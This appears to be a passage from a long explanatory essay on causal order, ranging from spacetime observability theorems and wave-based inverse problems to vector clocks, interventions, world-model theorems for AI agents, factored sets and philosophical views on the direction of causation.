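Norton points out that these results concern deduction, and scientists routinely go beyond what their data strictly imply. Nobody has ever seen a slit that leads to another copy of the universe, so it seems reasonable to expect none. Occam's razor likewise favours the original circle over one 27 times as long, on which everything an observer can see happens 27 times.

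Norton finds these inferences convincing but can't say what justifies them. Quantum theory can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay either, but it provides probabilities, such as 99.9 per cent for a decay within ten half-lives. Relativity provides no probabilities for the different ways spacetime might continue beyond an observer's past. A general rule that the future will resemble the past isn't reliable enough. Every observer so far has found that time continues for another millisecond, but observers in a universe that will eventually collapse would have found the same.

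Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, object that a spacetime can match a realistic one patch by patch and still be unrealistic. They propose a further condition, which Manchak's spacetimes fail. Linford agrees that the chains are implausible but replies that they are only one way of constructing a double, and that even if each double is very unlikely, it doesn't follow that their combined probability is low. He also constructs doubles of simple expanding universes that satisfy Einstein's equation and the usual conditions on energy, although the universes all begin with a singularity and one of the doubles contains paths with an infinite past. Because these are still cut-and-paste constructions, they show only that the standard local laws allow such doubles, not how seriously to take them.

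Stronger assumptions can restore uniqueness. In *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, Lesourd (2021) considers spacetimes in which space is finite and every light ray, if followed far enough, stops being the fastest route between its points. Some event then has a complete snapshot of space in its past, and this snapshot and the laws of physics together determine everything else. Lesourd proves that such a spacetime has no double among spacetimes that obey the same laws, are as large as possible and have no loops or holes. Manchak's chain doesn't qualify because it has holes. But the observer can't check the assumptions about the other spacetimes, because these again concern the whole of spacetime.

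### Mapping a region from arrival times

Observers can learn much more about the region within their reach. Kurylev, Lassas and Uhlmann (2014), in *Inverse problems for Lorentzian manifolds and non-linear hyperbolic equations*, first consider an observer who only receives signals. The observer has detectors throughout a thin tube around a worldline and knows the tube's geometry up to scale. Point sources flash at every event of some unknown region in the observer's past. For each flash, the observer records where and when light first reaches the tube, but not where that light came from. The observer records first arrivals because gravity can bend light so that one flash appears several times.

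Kurylev and colleagues prove that, with at least two dimensions of space, the full collection of arrival patterns determines the conformal geometry of the region. No two flashes produce the same pattern, so each pattern can stand for the event that produced it. Flashes with similar patterns are close together, so the observer can tell which events are near each other. The arrival times at a few suitably chosen detectors serve as coordinates. If several flashes lie on one light ray into the tube, their patterns all include that ray, so the observer can identify the light rays through the region and, from these, the light cones.

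The observer needs a tube because one detector gives only one number per flash. In flat spacetime, adding a second detector makes it possible to infer the flash's distance, because the wavefront's curvature depends on it. Suppose the detectors are one light-second apart, at right angles to the direction of the flash. If the flash is 100 light-seconds from the nearer detector, its light reaches the other about 0.005 seconds later. At 200 light-seconds the delay is half as long, and at a million it is half a microsecond. A thin tube is enough in principle only because the theorem assumes exact data.

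### Colliding waves as beacons

Nature doesn't provide a flash at every event, so Kurylev and colleagues let the observer create them. The observer sends waves from inside the tube and records what comes back to it. In this version of the theorem spacetime has four dimensions, and the waves obey

$$\Box_g u + a\,u^2 = f$$

where f is the signal sent, u is the resulting wave, and □<sub>g</sub> is the wave operator, which depends on the geometry. The coefficient a may vary but is never zero. The squared term makes the equation non-linear, which means that waves affect each other when they meet.

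Suppose the observer sends wave A alone, then wave B alone, and then both. If the equation were linear, the third response would be the sum of the first two. Here, squaring A + B also produces the term 2AB, which is zero except where the waves overlap. Any difference between the third response and the sum therefore carries information about places where the waves overlapped, even if the observer has never been there.

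The proof uses four waves. In four-dimensional spacetime, two wavefronts meet in a surface, three along a curve and four at a single event. The collision acts as a point source and sends out a spherical wave. The observer can vary the strengths of the four original waves to isolate the part of the response that depends on all of them, then record where that part first reaches the tube. Changing the waves' directions and timing moves the collision to a different event. The observer can thus produce the flashes that the first theorem requires.

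This works for events that a signal sent after the observer starts can reach, and from which another signal can return before the observer stops. These events form a causal diamond. In flat spacetime, an observer at rest who experiments for ten years can map events up to five light-years away. The diamond lies entirely in the past of its final event, so the result is compatible with Manchak's theorem. The result does assume that spacetime is globally hyperbolic.

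Like causal order, the data do not determine the scale of the geometry. In a region without matter, Einstein's equation can determine the scale if a path through empty space connects the region to the tube, where the observer can measure the scale directly. Kurylev and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for linear waves as unsolved when the geometry varies freely over time.

### Fewer detectors, different clocks

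*Determining Lorentzian manifold from non-linear wave observation at a single point* (Nursultanov, Oksanen and Tzou, 2023) showed that a single detector is enough, though the sources must still fill a tube around the detector's worldline. A returning wave may miss the worldline, so the observer sends additional waves that collide with it inside the tube and relay its information to the detector. The proof needs combinations of seven signals. It uses a wave equation with u³ in place of u² and recovers the same diamond, again up to scale.

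Later work relaxes other requirements. *The Dirichlet-to-Neumann map for Lorentzian Calderón problems with data on disjoint sets* (2025) places senders and receivers on separate parts of a region's boundary and recovers the boundary's conformal geometry wherever enough signals pass. *Stability for a formally determined Lorentzian inverse problem* (2026) gives conditions under which the error in the answer is at most a constant times the error in the measurements, but it assumes the observer already knows the geometry and recovers a term in the wave equation instead.

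*Optical and ADM Tomography from Directed Causal Arrival Times* (2026) examines what arrival times measure. In a spacetime that doesn't change or rotate, they give the time light takes to cross space, which can differ from the length a ruler would measure. In a rotating spacetime, a signal may take longer from A to B than from B to A. The paper shows that these one-way times depend on how the clocks are set as well as on the spacetime.

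For example, suppose a signal appears to take 10 seconds from A to B and 8 seconds back. Rotation could cause the difference, or the signal could take 9 seconds each way and B's clock could be one second ahead. Adding a third station, C, can distinguish these explanations. If a signal takes 30 seconds to go from A to B to C and back to A, but 24 seconds in the opposite direction, resetting the clocks can't remove the difference, because each clock's error cancels over a full circuit.

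### What is true at an event

These theorems describe smooth spacetimes. In *The Internal Description of a Causal Set* (2000), the physicist Fotini Markopoulou describes causal sets from the inside. Each event has its own list of facts, containing only what lies in its past, instead of one list for the whole causal set. If x comes before y, everything on x's list is also on y's.

In the five-event example, a comes before everything else, b and c both come before d, and c comes before e. Each event counts as part of its own past. Markopoulou's truth value for "b has happened" at a given event is the set of events, from that event onwards, that have b in their past.

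| At event | Events from here onwards | Those with b in their past | "b has happened" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b, c, d, e | b, d | Undecided |
| b | b, d | b, d | True |
| c | c, d, e | d | Undecided |
| d | d | d | True |
| e | e | None | False |

At c, the statement isn't true, because b is not in the past of c. It isn't false either, because "false" means that news of b will never arrive, and the news will arrive at d. The statement is false at e, where the news never arrives, even though b is part of the causal set. The usual rule that every statement is either true or false therefore fails, and the resulting system is intuitionistic logic.

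The same logic describes Malament's point about loops in time. Once "There is a loop" becomes true for an observer, it stays true. "There is no loop" is true only if no later event will have a loop in its past, which the observer's data can't establish.

### Programs without a common clock

Computer scientists face a similar problem when programs on different machines work together. The machines' clocks disagree slightly, and messages can take any amount of time to arrive. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines an order that doesn't depend on clocks. One event happened before another if the first comes earlier in the same program, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. The result is a partial order, which Lamport compared to the causal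 order of relativity.

Unlike first light, messages can arrive in the wrong order even when their sending events are ordered. Suppose program P sends a question to programs Q and R. Q receives it and sends R an answer, but P's message to R is slow, so R receives the answer before the question.

Lamport gave each program a counter that goes up by one at every event. Each message carries the sender's count, and if that count is higher than the receiver's, the receiver raises its own to match before adding one. An event that happened before another always has the lower count. But a lower count doesn't prove that one event happened before the other, so the counts, much like a single observer's log, don't show which pairs are unordered.

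Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, solve this problem. Each program keeps a list of how many events it knows about in each program, including itself. At each event, it adds one to its own entry. Each message carries the sender's list, and when a program receives one, it also raises any lower entries in its own list to match.

| Event | Lamport's counter | Vector clock (P, Q, R) |
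|---|---|---|
| P sends the question | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| P sends the note | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Q receives the question | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Q sends the answer | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| R receives the answer | 4 | (1, 2, 1) |
| R receives the question | 5 | (1, 2, 2) |
| R receives the note | 6 | (2, 2, 3) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its entries is higher and at least one is lower. The question, at (1, 0, 0), therefore came before the answer, at (1, 2, 0). The note, at (2, 0, 0), is higher than the answer in the first entry and lower in the second, so the two are unordered, although Lamport's counter puts the note first. R can also detect that something is missing if the answer arrives before the question. The 1 in the answer's first entry counts an event in P that R has no record of, so R can hold the answer back until the question arrives.

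### One entry per program

A list with an entry for every program becomes long when there are many programs. Bernadette Charron-Bost proved in 1991 that, for any number n of programs, some pattern of messages requires lists of n entries to show the order by this kind of comparison.

For three programs, six events are enough to prove this. Each program sends one message and then receives one, with P sending to Q, Q to R and R to P. When Q receives its message, it has information about P's sending but not R's. Likewise, when R receives its message, it has no information about P's sending, and when P receives its message, it has none about Q's. This gives three unordered pairs, each a sending and a receipt.

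For each of these pairs, some entry must be higher for the sending than for the receipt, or the lists would wrongly put the sending first. Suppose the same entry is higher for R's sending than for Q's receipt, and higher for P's sending than for R's receipt. P's sending happened before Q's receipt, so its entry is no higher than that of Q's receipt, and therefore lower than that of R's sending. But R's sending happened before R's receipt, so its entry is no higher than that of R's receipt, and therefore lower than that of P's sending, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any two of the pairs, so each pair needs its own entry.

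With n programs, each sends its message to every other program except one neighbour, and the same argument gives n pairs that need n entries. Events in flat spacetime with at least two dimensions of space can form this pattern for any n, so no finite number of observers' arrival rankings can determine the order of all events there, although two rankings were enough with one dimension of space.

Someone who knows the geometry of flat spacetime needs much less information. Four coordinates per event and the light-cone rule are enough to determine whether one event could have influenced another, however many observers there are. Programs can't use this shortcut, because the order of their events depends on which messages they actually sent. With 1,000 programs and four bytes per entry, a full vector clock adds 4,000 bytes to every message, even a message of one word. Programs can shorten their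 messages by sending only the entries that have changed, but each program must still store a full list.

An embedded agent that wants to know which of its neighbours could have influenced which others faces the same demand on memory. If it keeps lists of this kind, they can take memory in proportion to the number of neighbours. A single counter takes much less, but the agent could not then tell a neighbour who might have acted on another's message from one who never received it.

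## What an agent can learn about causal order by acting

The islander's records left the direction of one arrow undecided. The market stall is closed on 80 per cent of windy days and 20 per cent of calm days, which could mean that wind closes the stall or that a closed stall brings wind. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so more records of the same kind would not settle the direction, but the islander could settle it by taking control of the stall.

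### Closing the stall on a coin toss

Suppose the stallholder agrees to let a coin decide. On heads the stall stays closed and on tails it opens, whatever the weather. Half of all days are windy. The two graphs agree about ordinary days but not about coin days:

| Share of days that are windy | If wind affects the stall | If the stall affects wind |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days, stall closed | 80% | 80% |
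| Ordinary days, stall open | 20% | 20% |
| Coin days, stall closed | 50% | 80% |
| Coin days, stall open | 50% | 20% |

An intervention replaces whatever normally determines a variable and leaves everything else alone. If wind affects the stall, setting the stall by coin flip removes that arrow, so the stall no longer carries information about wind, but if the stall affects wind, the arrow remains. The notation do(closed) means that the stall was closed from outside. P(windy | closed) is 0.8 under both graphs, while P(windy | do(closed)) is 0.5 if wind affects the stall and 0.8 if the stall affects wind.

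Twenty days of opening or closing the stall by coin flip are usually enough to tell the two graphs apart. If the stall affects the wind, about 16 of those days should be either closed and windy or open and calm. If it doesn't, about 10 should be. A count of exactly 10 favours the graph without that effect by about 87 to 1.

The experiment would still not prove that wind closes the stall, because acting on a variable shows what depends on it but not what it normally depends on. If the season affects both the wind and the stall, the results on coin days would be the same as if the wind affected the stall directly. To separate these explanations, the islander would have to control the wind.

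### Actions with causes of their own

The coin is useful because nothing that affects the wind also affects how the coin lands. An embedded agent can't assume this about its own choices, because they have causes inside the world.

Suppose the islander stops using the coin and closes the stall on days picked "at random". Falling air pressure gives the islander a headache, and headaches make closing more likely, so the stall is closed on 60 per cent of windy days and 40 per cent of calm ones. It is then windy on 60 per cent of closed days and 40 per cent of open days. The islander would conclude that closing the stall raises the chance of wind by 20 percentage points, when it has no effect. Comparing only days with equal air pressure would correct the mistake, but an agent rarely knows all the causes of its own choices.

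A related mistake can arise in sequence models, which learn from records to predict what comes next, as language models do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize.

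Now the model makes the choice itself. It picks box 1 at random, treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and infers that the prize must be in box 1. It assigns success a probability of 100 per cent, though its real chance is one half. If the expert had been right only 90 per cent of the time, the model would assign success a probability of 90 per cent, and its real chance would still be one half.

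The error comes from one factor in the calculation. After action a and observation o, the model weighs each possible arrangement θ of the boxes by

$$P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The middle factor is the probability that the expert would choose a if the arrangement were θ. It is evidence about θ only when the expert, rather than the model, chose the action. Leaving it out treats the action as an intervention, so the model learns only from the action's effects. The problem disappears if the model observes what the expert observed. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a model to treat its actions as interventions, if the error signal is based on what the expert would have done in the model's place.

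Leaving the factor out is correct only if the prize is placed before the choice. If a machine put the prize in whichever box someone reached for, choosing box 1 would cause the prize to be there. The expert's recordings are consistent with both orders, so the model can't calculate the effect of its own choice from them. But it can rule out the machine if it chooses a box and finds a frog, because the machine would have put the prize in that box.

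### What adapting to changes requires

An agent that chooses well after someone changes its environment must have the relevant causal relations right. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The environment is a set of variables that includes every common cause, and each variable has finitely many values. The agent makes one decision, which affects its payoff but not the environment, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. Someone then makes local interventions, each of which changes one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing the wind at calm or swapping "open" and "closed". The agent is told which change took place, or the odds of several possible changes, and has to decide without retraining.

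If an agent's decisions are optimal for every such mixture of changes, we can use them to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, which have zero volume in the space of possible environments.

The proof looks for mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to walk to the market. It gains 1 if the stall is open, loses 1 if it is closed, and gets 0 at home. Someone will hold the stall open with probability q, and will otherwise make the day windy and leave the stall alone. If the stall is open on 20 per cent of windy days because of the wind, the chance of finding it open is

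$$q + 0.2\,(1-q)$$

This exceeds one half when q is more than 0.375. If wind had no effect on the stall, going would be worthwhile for any q above zero. Someone who sees the agent start going when q passes 0.375 can infer the 20 per cent, even if the agent never states it.

Real agents make mistakes, which makes the inferred figure less precise. If this agent's regret, its loss compared with the best decision, can be as high as 0.05, it could switch anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.41, and the inferred figure could be anything from 16 to 24 per cent. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered causal graph may omit weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

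The assumptions are demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every variable, including ones it can't see. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that no general agent is competent everywhere, and that one badly understood step can ruin a worst-case guarantee even when the step hardly matters in practice. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

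More basically, the theorem assumes a competent agent and doesn't explain how it became competent. If the training data leave the direction of an arrow open, as the islander's passive records do, no training method can guarantee that competence. Watching the agent under ordinary conditions may not reveal which causal model it has learned. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two internal causal models that fit the same data but favour opposite decisions after an intervention.

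### What reaching goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees them fully and can get from any one to any other. At each time step, the current state and the agent's action lead to the next state with fixed probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't randomize and that, for every goal with up to n successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

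The proof reads the probabilities from bets. Suppose the agent has to pull a lever 100 times and commit beforehand to one of two goals: a light comes on at most k times, or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the light must come on about 30 per cent of the time. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

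$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for goals with 51 subgoals. Reducing this bound tenfold takes goals with about 5,000 subgoals. An agent that cares only about the next step needs no model, because its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee placed no useful limit on the error. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

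The recovered model contains less causal order than the 2024 theorem provides. If wind and stall are parts of the same state, almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with a causal arrow in either direction between them. The order of the steps is also an input, as it is for AIXI. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. They also caution that the theorem doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan.

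Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General agents contain world models, even under partial observability and stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. With goals that have just two alternatives, the error shrinks as (log n)/n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over the test goals. Long goals alone then don't remove the error, and an average regret of 2 per cent allows errors of 2 to 3 percentage points however large n is.

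Nayebi also states an assumption that matters for embedded agents, which is that choosing an action amounts to an intervention. The recovered probabilities describe the effects of actions only if this holds, and any gap between choosing and intervening adds to the error bound. For the islander with the headaches, the gap is 10 percentage points, since 60 per cent of the days chosen for closing are windy, compared with 50 per cent of days chosen by coin toss. Even without a gap, the probabilities don't determine what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

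### Learning order from passive records

These theorems don't show whether training produces causal knowledge. Arpit (2026) tested this in *CausalNTP* by training transformers, the networks behind most language models, on artificial data from random causal graphs with 64 variables. Each variable's parents determined its value, and the sign of that value was then reversed at random a quarter of the time. Each training example listed some of the variables with their values, and the network had to predict each value from the earlier ones. In the test, the network predicted the value of a variable whose parents had already appeared, and Arpit scored the prediction against the value those parents implied, before any sign reversal.

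Networks with 5 to 85 million parameters were trained on 100,000 examples. Some saw only examples that listed causes before effects, so they had no practice with effects that came first. When given such effects at test time, they used them anyway, and their errors grew with the number of effects. Networks trained on shuffled examples learned to rely on effects and did worst when none were available. Arpit proves that the best predictor for shuffled data must behave this way. An effect carries information about whether the sign changed, so using it improves predictions of the recorded value but worsens predictions of the value the parents imply.

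Arpit then trained networks to give the same prediction whether or not effects came first, which brought their errors close to the theoretical benchmark. A version of this training for language models raised accuracy on school mathematics problems containing irrelevant sentences or false hints from 60.0 to 70.6 per cent. When a tenth of the training answers were wrong, it raised accuracy from 44.1 to 59.9 per cent.

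Inferring causes from their effects is a mistake only for some purposes. A late ferry is good evidence of wind, and a forecaster should use it. The experiment shows that ordinary training does not reward a network for ignoring effects, but the network might still represent the difference between causes and effects.

In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) looked for such a representation in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The data came from three sets of symbols, each with one cause and two effects. An effect matched its cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set, and shuffling removed positional clues. The networks learned that the effects are independent given the cause. Changing the cause shifted their predictions by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60, while changing the other effect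 made almost no difference. Their internal representations also separated causes from effects. For one set, the networks never had to predict the cause from both effects during training, but they later predicted it from both far better than a random baseline.

But the same data would arise if one "effect" caused the "cause", which then caused the other "effect". The networks had identified the middle variable, but no network could have learned the direction of the arrows from these data.

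An agent can also learn some causal structure from interventions by others. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), models trained on demonstrations recovered causal mechanisms better when the data included stronger interventions.

Models also retain traces of the order in which they were trained on information. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained the language model Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, including names it was not trained on. After 30 more passes through all the facts in mixed order, accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Retraining the model on an old set made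 that set look the most recent. The traces therefore reflect when the model received information rather than when the events happened.

### When "intervening" is not well defined

Some variables can be set in more than one way. An agent could give two dice a mean of 4 by setting them to 4 and 4, or to 2 and 6. If a double wins a prize, only the first method wins it, so "the effect of setting the mean to 4" has no definite value. The same problem arises with a person's socioeconomic status, which could be raised through education or a better job.

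Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, define interventions only on the treatment whose effect they want to know. They add a switch that either stays idle, so the treatment arises as usual, or sets the treatment to a chosen value. Ordinary records cover only cases where the switch is idle. The question is when another observed variable can stand in for the switch.

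Suppose some doctors in a hospital prescribe a drug more often than others, so the duty roster affects who gets it. Suppose also that once we know whether a patient got the drug, knowing the roster doesn't help us predict recovery. If the severity of the illness affected both prescription and recovery, getting the drug would be a collider, meaning a common effect of roster and severity. Among treated patients, the roster would then help us predict severity and therefore recovery. Since it doesn't, severity seems not to be distorting the comparison, and the roster can stand in for the switch.

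This argument can fail in two ways. The roster might be associated with better recovery among severely ill patients and worse recovery among the others, so that the differences cancel. Or the doctors might give the drug to almost all severe cases and almost nobody else. We can then infer severity from treatment alone, so the roster adds no information, even though severity badly distorts the comparison.

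The usual approach excludes such cases by assuming faithfulness. Soares and colleagues instead assume that a weak overall association limits how large the hidden, cancelling differences can be. They also assume that the near-copying explanation becomes less plausible as the roster's association with the treatment grows stronger. They estimate how tight these limits are using data from similar hospitals that have both ordinary records and randomized trials.

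The method therefore requires either some trials or strong prior assumptions. We must also know in advance that the roster comes before the treatment. The method further assumes that the agents who set the switch are outside the system, so nothing in the system can change their behaviour. A trial that assigns treatment at random comes close to meeting this last assumption, but an embedded agent acting on its own judgement may not.

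### What an agent may treat as observed

An embedded agent also can't take observation for granted. Normally, someone who sees that an event has happened can ignore the possibilities in which it didn't. Garrabrant uses factored sets to define when this is safe. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if two conditions hold:

- A is structurally independent of whether E happens.
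- Given that E does not happen, A is structurally independent of W.

For example, suppose the islander is deciding what to do if the ferry is late. The decision doesn't affect whether the ferry is late, and it makes no difference on days when the ferry is on time. So the islander can decide as if the ferry were certain to be late.

In transparent Newcomb, a thought experiment by Gary Drescher, a reliable predictor places two glass boxes before the agent. One always contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing the money in it. Whether the million is there depends on how the agent chooses, even though the agent sees it before choosing and is tempted to take both boxes. The first condition therefore fails, and the agent does not observe, in Garrabrant's sense, that the box is full.

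Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem violates the other condition. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent sees tails. Its choice doesn't affect the coin, but it affects what happens on heads. Agents who would pay gain $4,950 on average, while those who would refuse gain nothing. The definition doesn't settle whether the agent should pay after seeing tails, but it undermines the argument that heads no longer matters.

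Exact independence is a strict standard. If the neighbours learn what the islander would do when the ferry is late, and treat the islander differently because of it, the decision also matters on days when the ferry is on time. Garrabrant suggests that agents may have to assume independences that are only approximately true. The definition doesn't specify how much error is acceptable.

### The loop between forecast and choice

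A chess player chooses a move by forecasting how the game will go. The move affects the game, and the game seems to determine which forecast is accurate. Drawing these three dependencies as arrows gives a loop, which a causal graph can't contain.

In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant suggests that such loops come from confusing a variable with a coarser version of it. The forecast "White wins" contains much less information than the complete game. In structural time, a coarse version is never later than the detailed one, so the forecast can come before the move and the move before the game. Suppose White is certain to win from the current position, has two equally good moves, and picks one on a whim:

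| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Forecast that White wins | Position |
| White's move | Position, White's whim |
| Complete game | Position, White's whim, Black's whims |

Each history contains the one above it, so there is no loop. The forecast is a coarse version of the game, because anyone who knows the complete game knows who won.

This works because White's whim can't change the result. If White sometimes blundered, the forecast would sometimes be wrong, so it would no longer be a coarse version of the game. Filan raises the problem of mistaken forecasts, and Garrabrant replies that a simplified description may still treat them as exact. Another difficulty is that players also forecast the results of moves they reject. Those games never take place, so the forecasts are not coarse versions of anything that happens.

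Garrabrant takes a different view of the original Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can't see the prediction. If the predictor is perfect, the prediction and the choice are a single variable, which affects both the contents of the box and what the agent takes. The case is harder if the agent can work out what the predictor expects, because it could then do the opposite. The agent also can't contain a complete simulation of itself, so any prediction it examines must leave out detail.

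Garrabrant proposed the fix in 2021 as a possibility, but did not prove that it removes such loops in general or give a procedure for an agent to find suitable factors from its own experience. Inference from probabilities would also face the problem of the fair coins, which no factored-set model fits.

### Does the direction depend on the agent?

The philosopher Huw Price argues that the direction of causation partly reflects the situation of the agents who use the concept. When we deliberate, we treat our choice as open and hold fixed whatever we could already know. Because we have records only of the past, we hold the past fixed and regard the future as what our choice affects. A creature that remembered what we call the future and acted on what we call the past would take causation to run the other way, and Price sees no further fact that would make it wrong.

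Peter Evans, Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel give a physical model of this view. Their causal agent is a machine with sensors, actuators and a learning part, and an energy supply keeps it far from equilibrium. It learns how its sensor records depend on its actions. On their account, causal relations are these learned relations inside the machine. These relations aren't arbitrary, because machines with the same hardware in the same environment learn the same ones.

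The opposing view is that the asymmetry exists in the world independently of agents. Two gases at different temperatures produce colliders that point forward in time whether or not anyone acts on the gases. Memories, sensors and deliberation also depend on the increase of entropy, so the agent's perspective seems to result from the asymmetry rather than create it. But at equilibrium, the direction of the arrows depended on which velocities the observer recorded, much as Price would expect.

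Both sides can accept that creatures in a region where entropy decreased towards our future would remember and act in the opposite direction in time to us. They disagree about whether "cause" describes the region itself or its relation to the creatures there. The islander's coin tosses cannot settle this, because on both views closing the stall will leave the wind unchanged.
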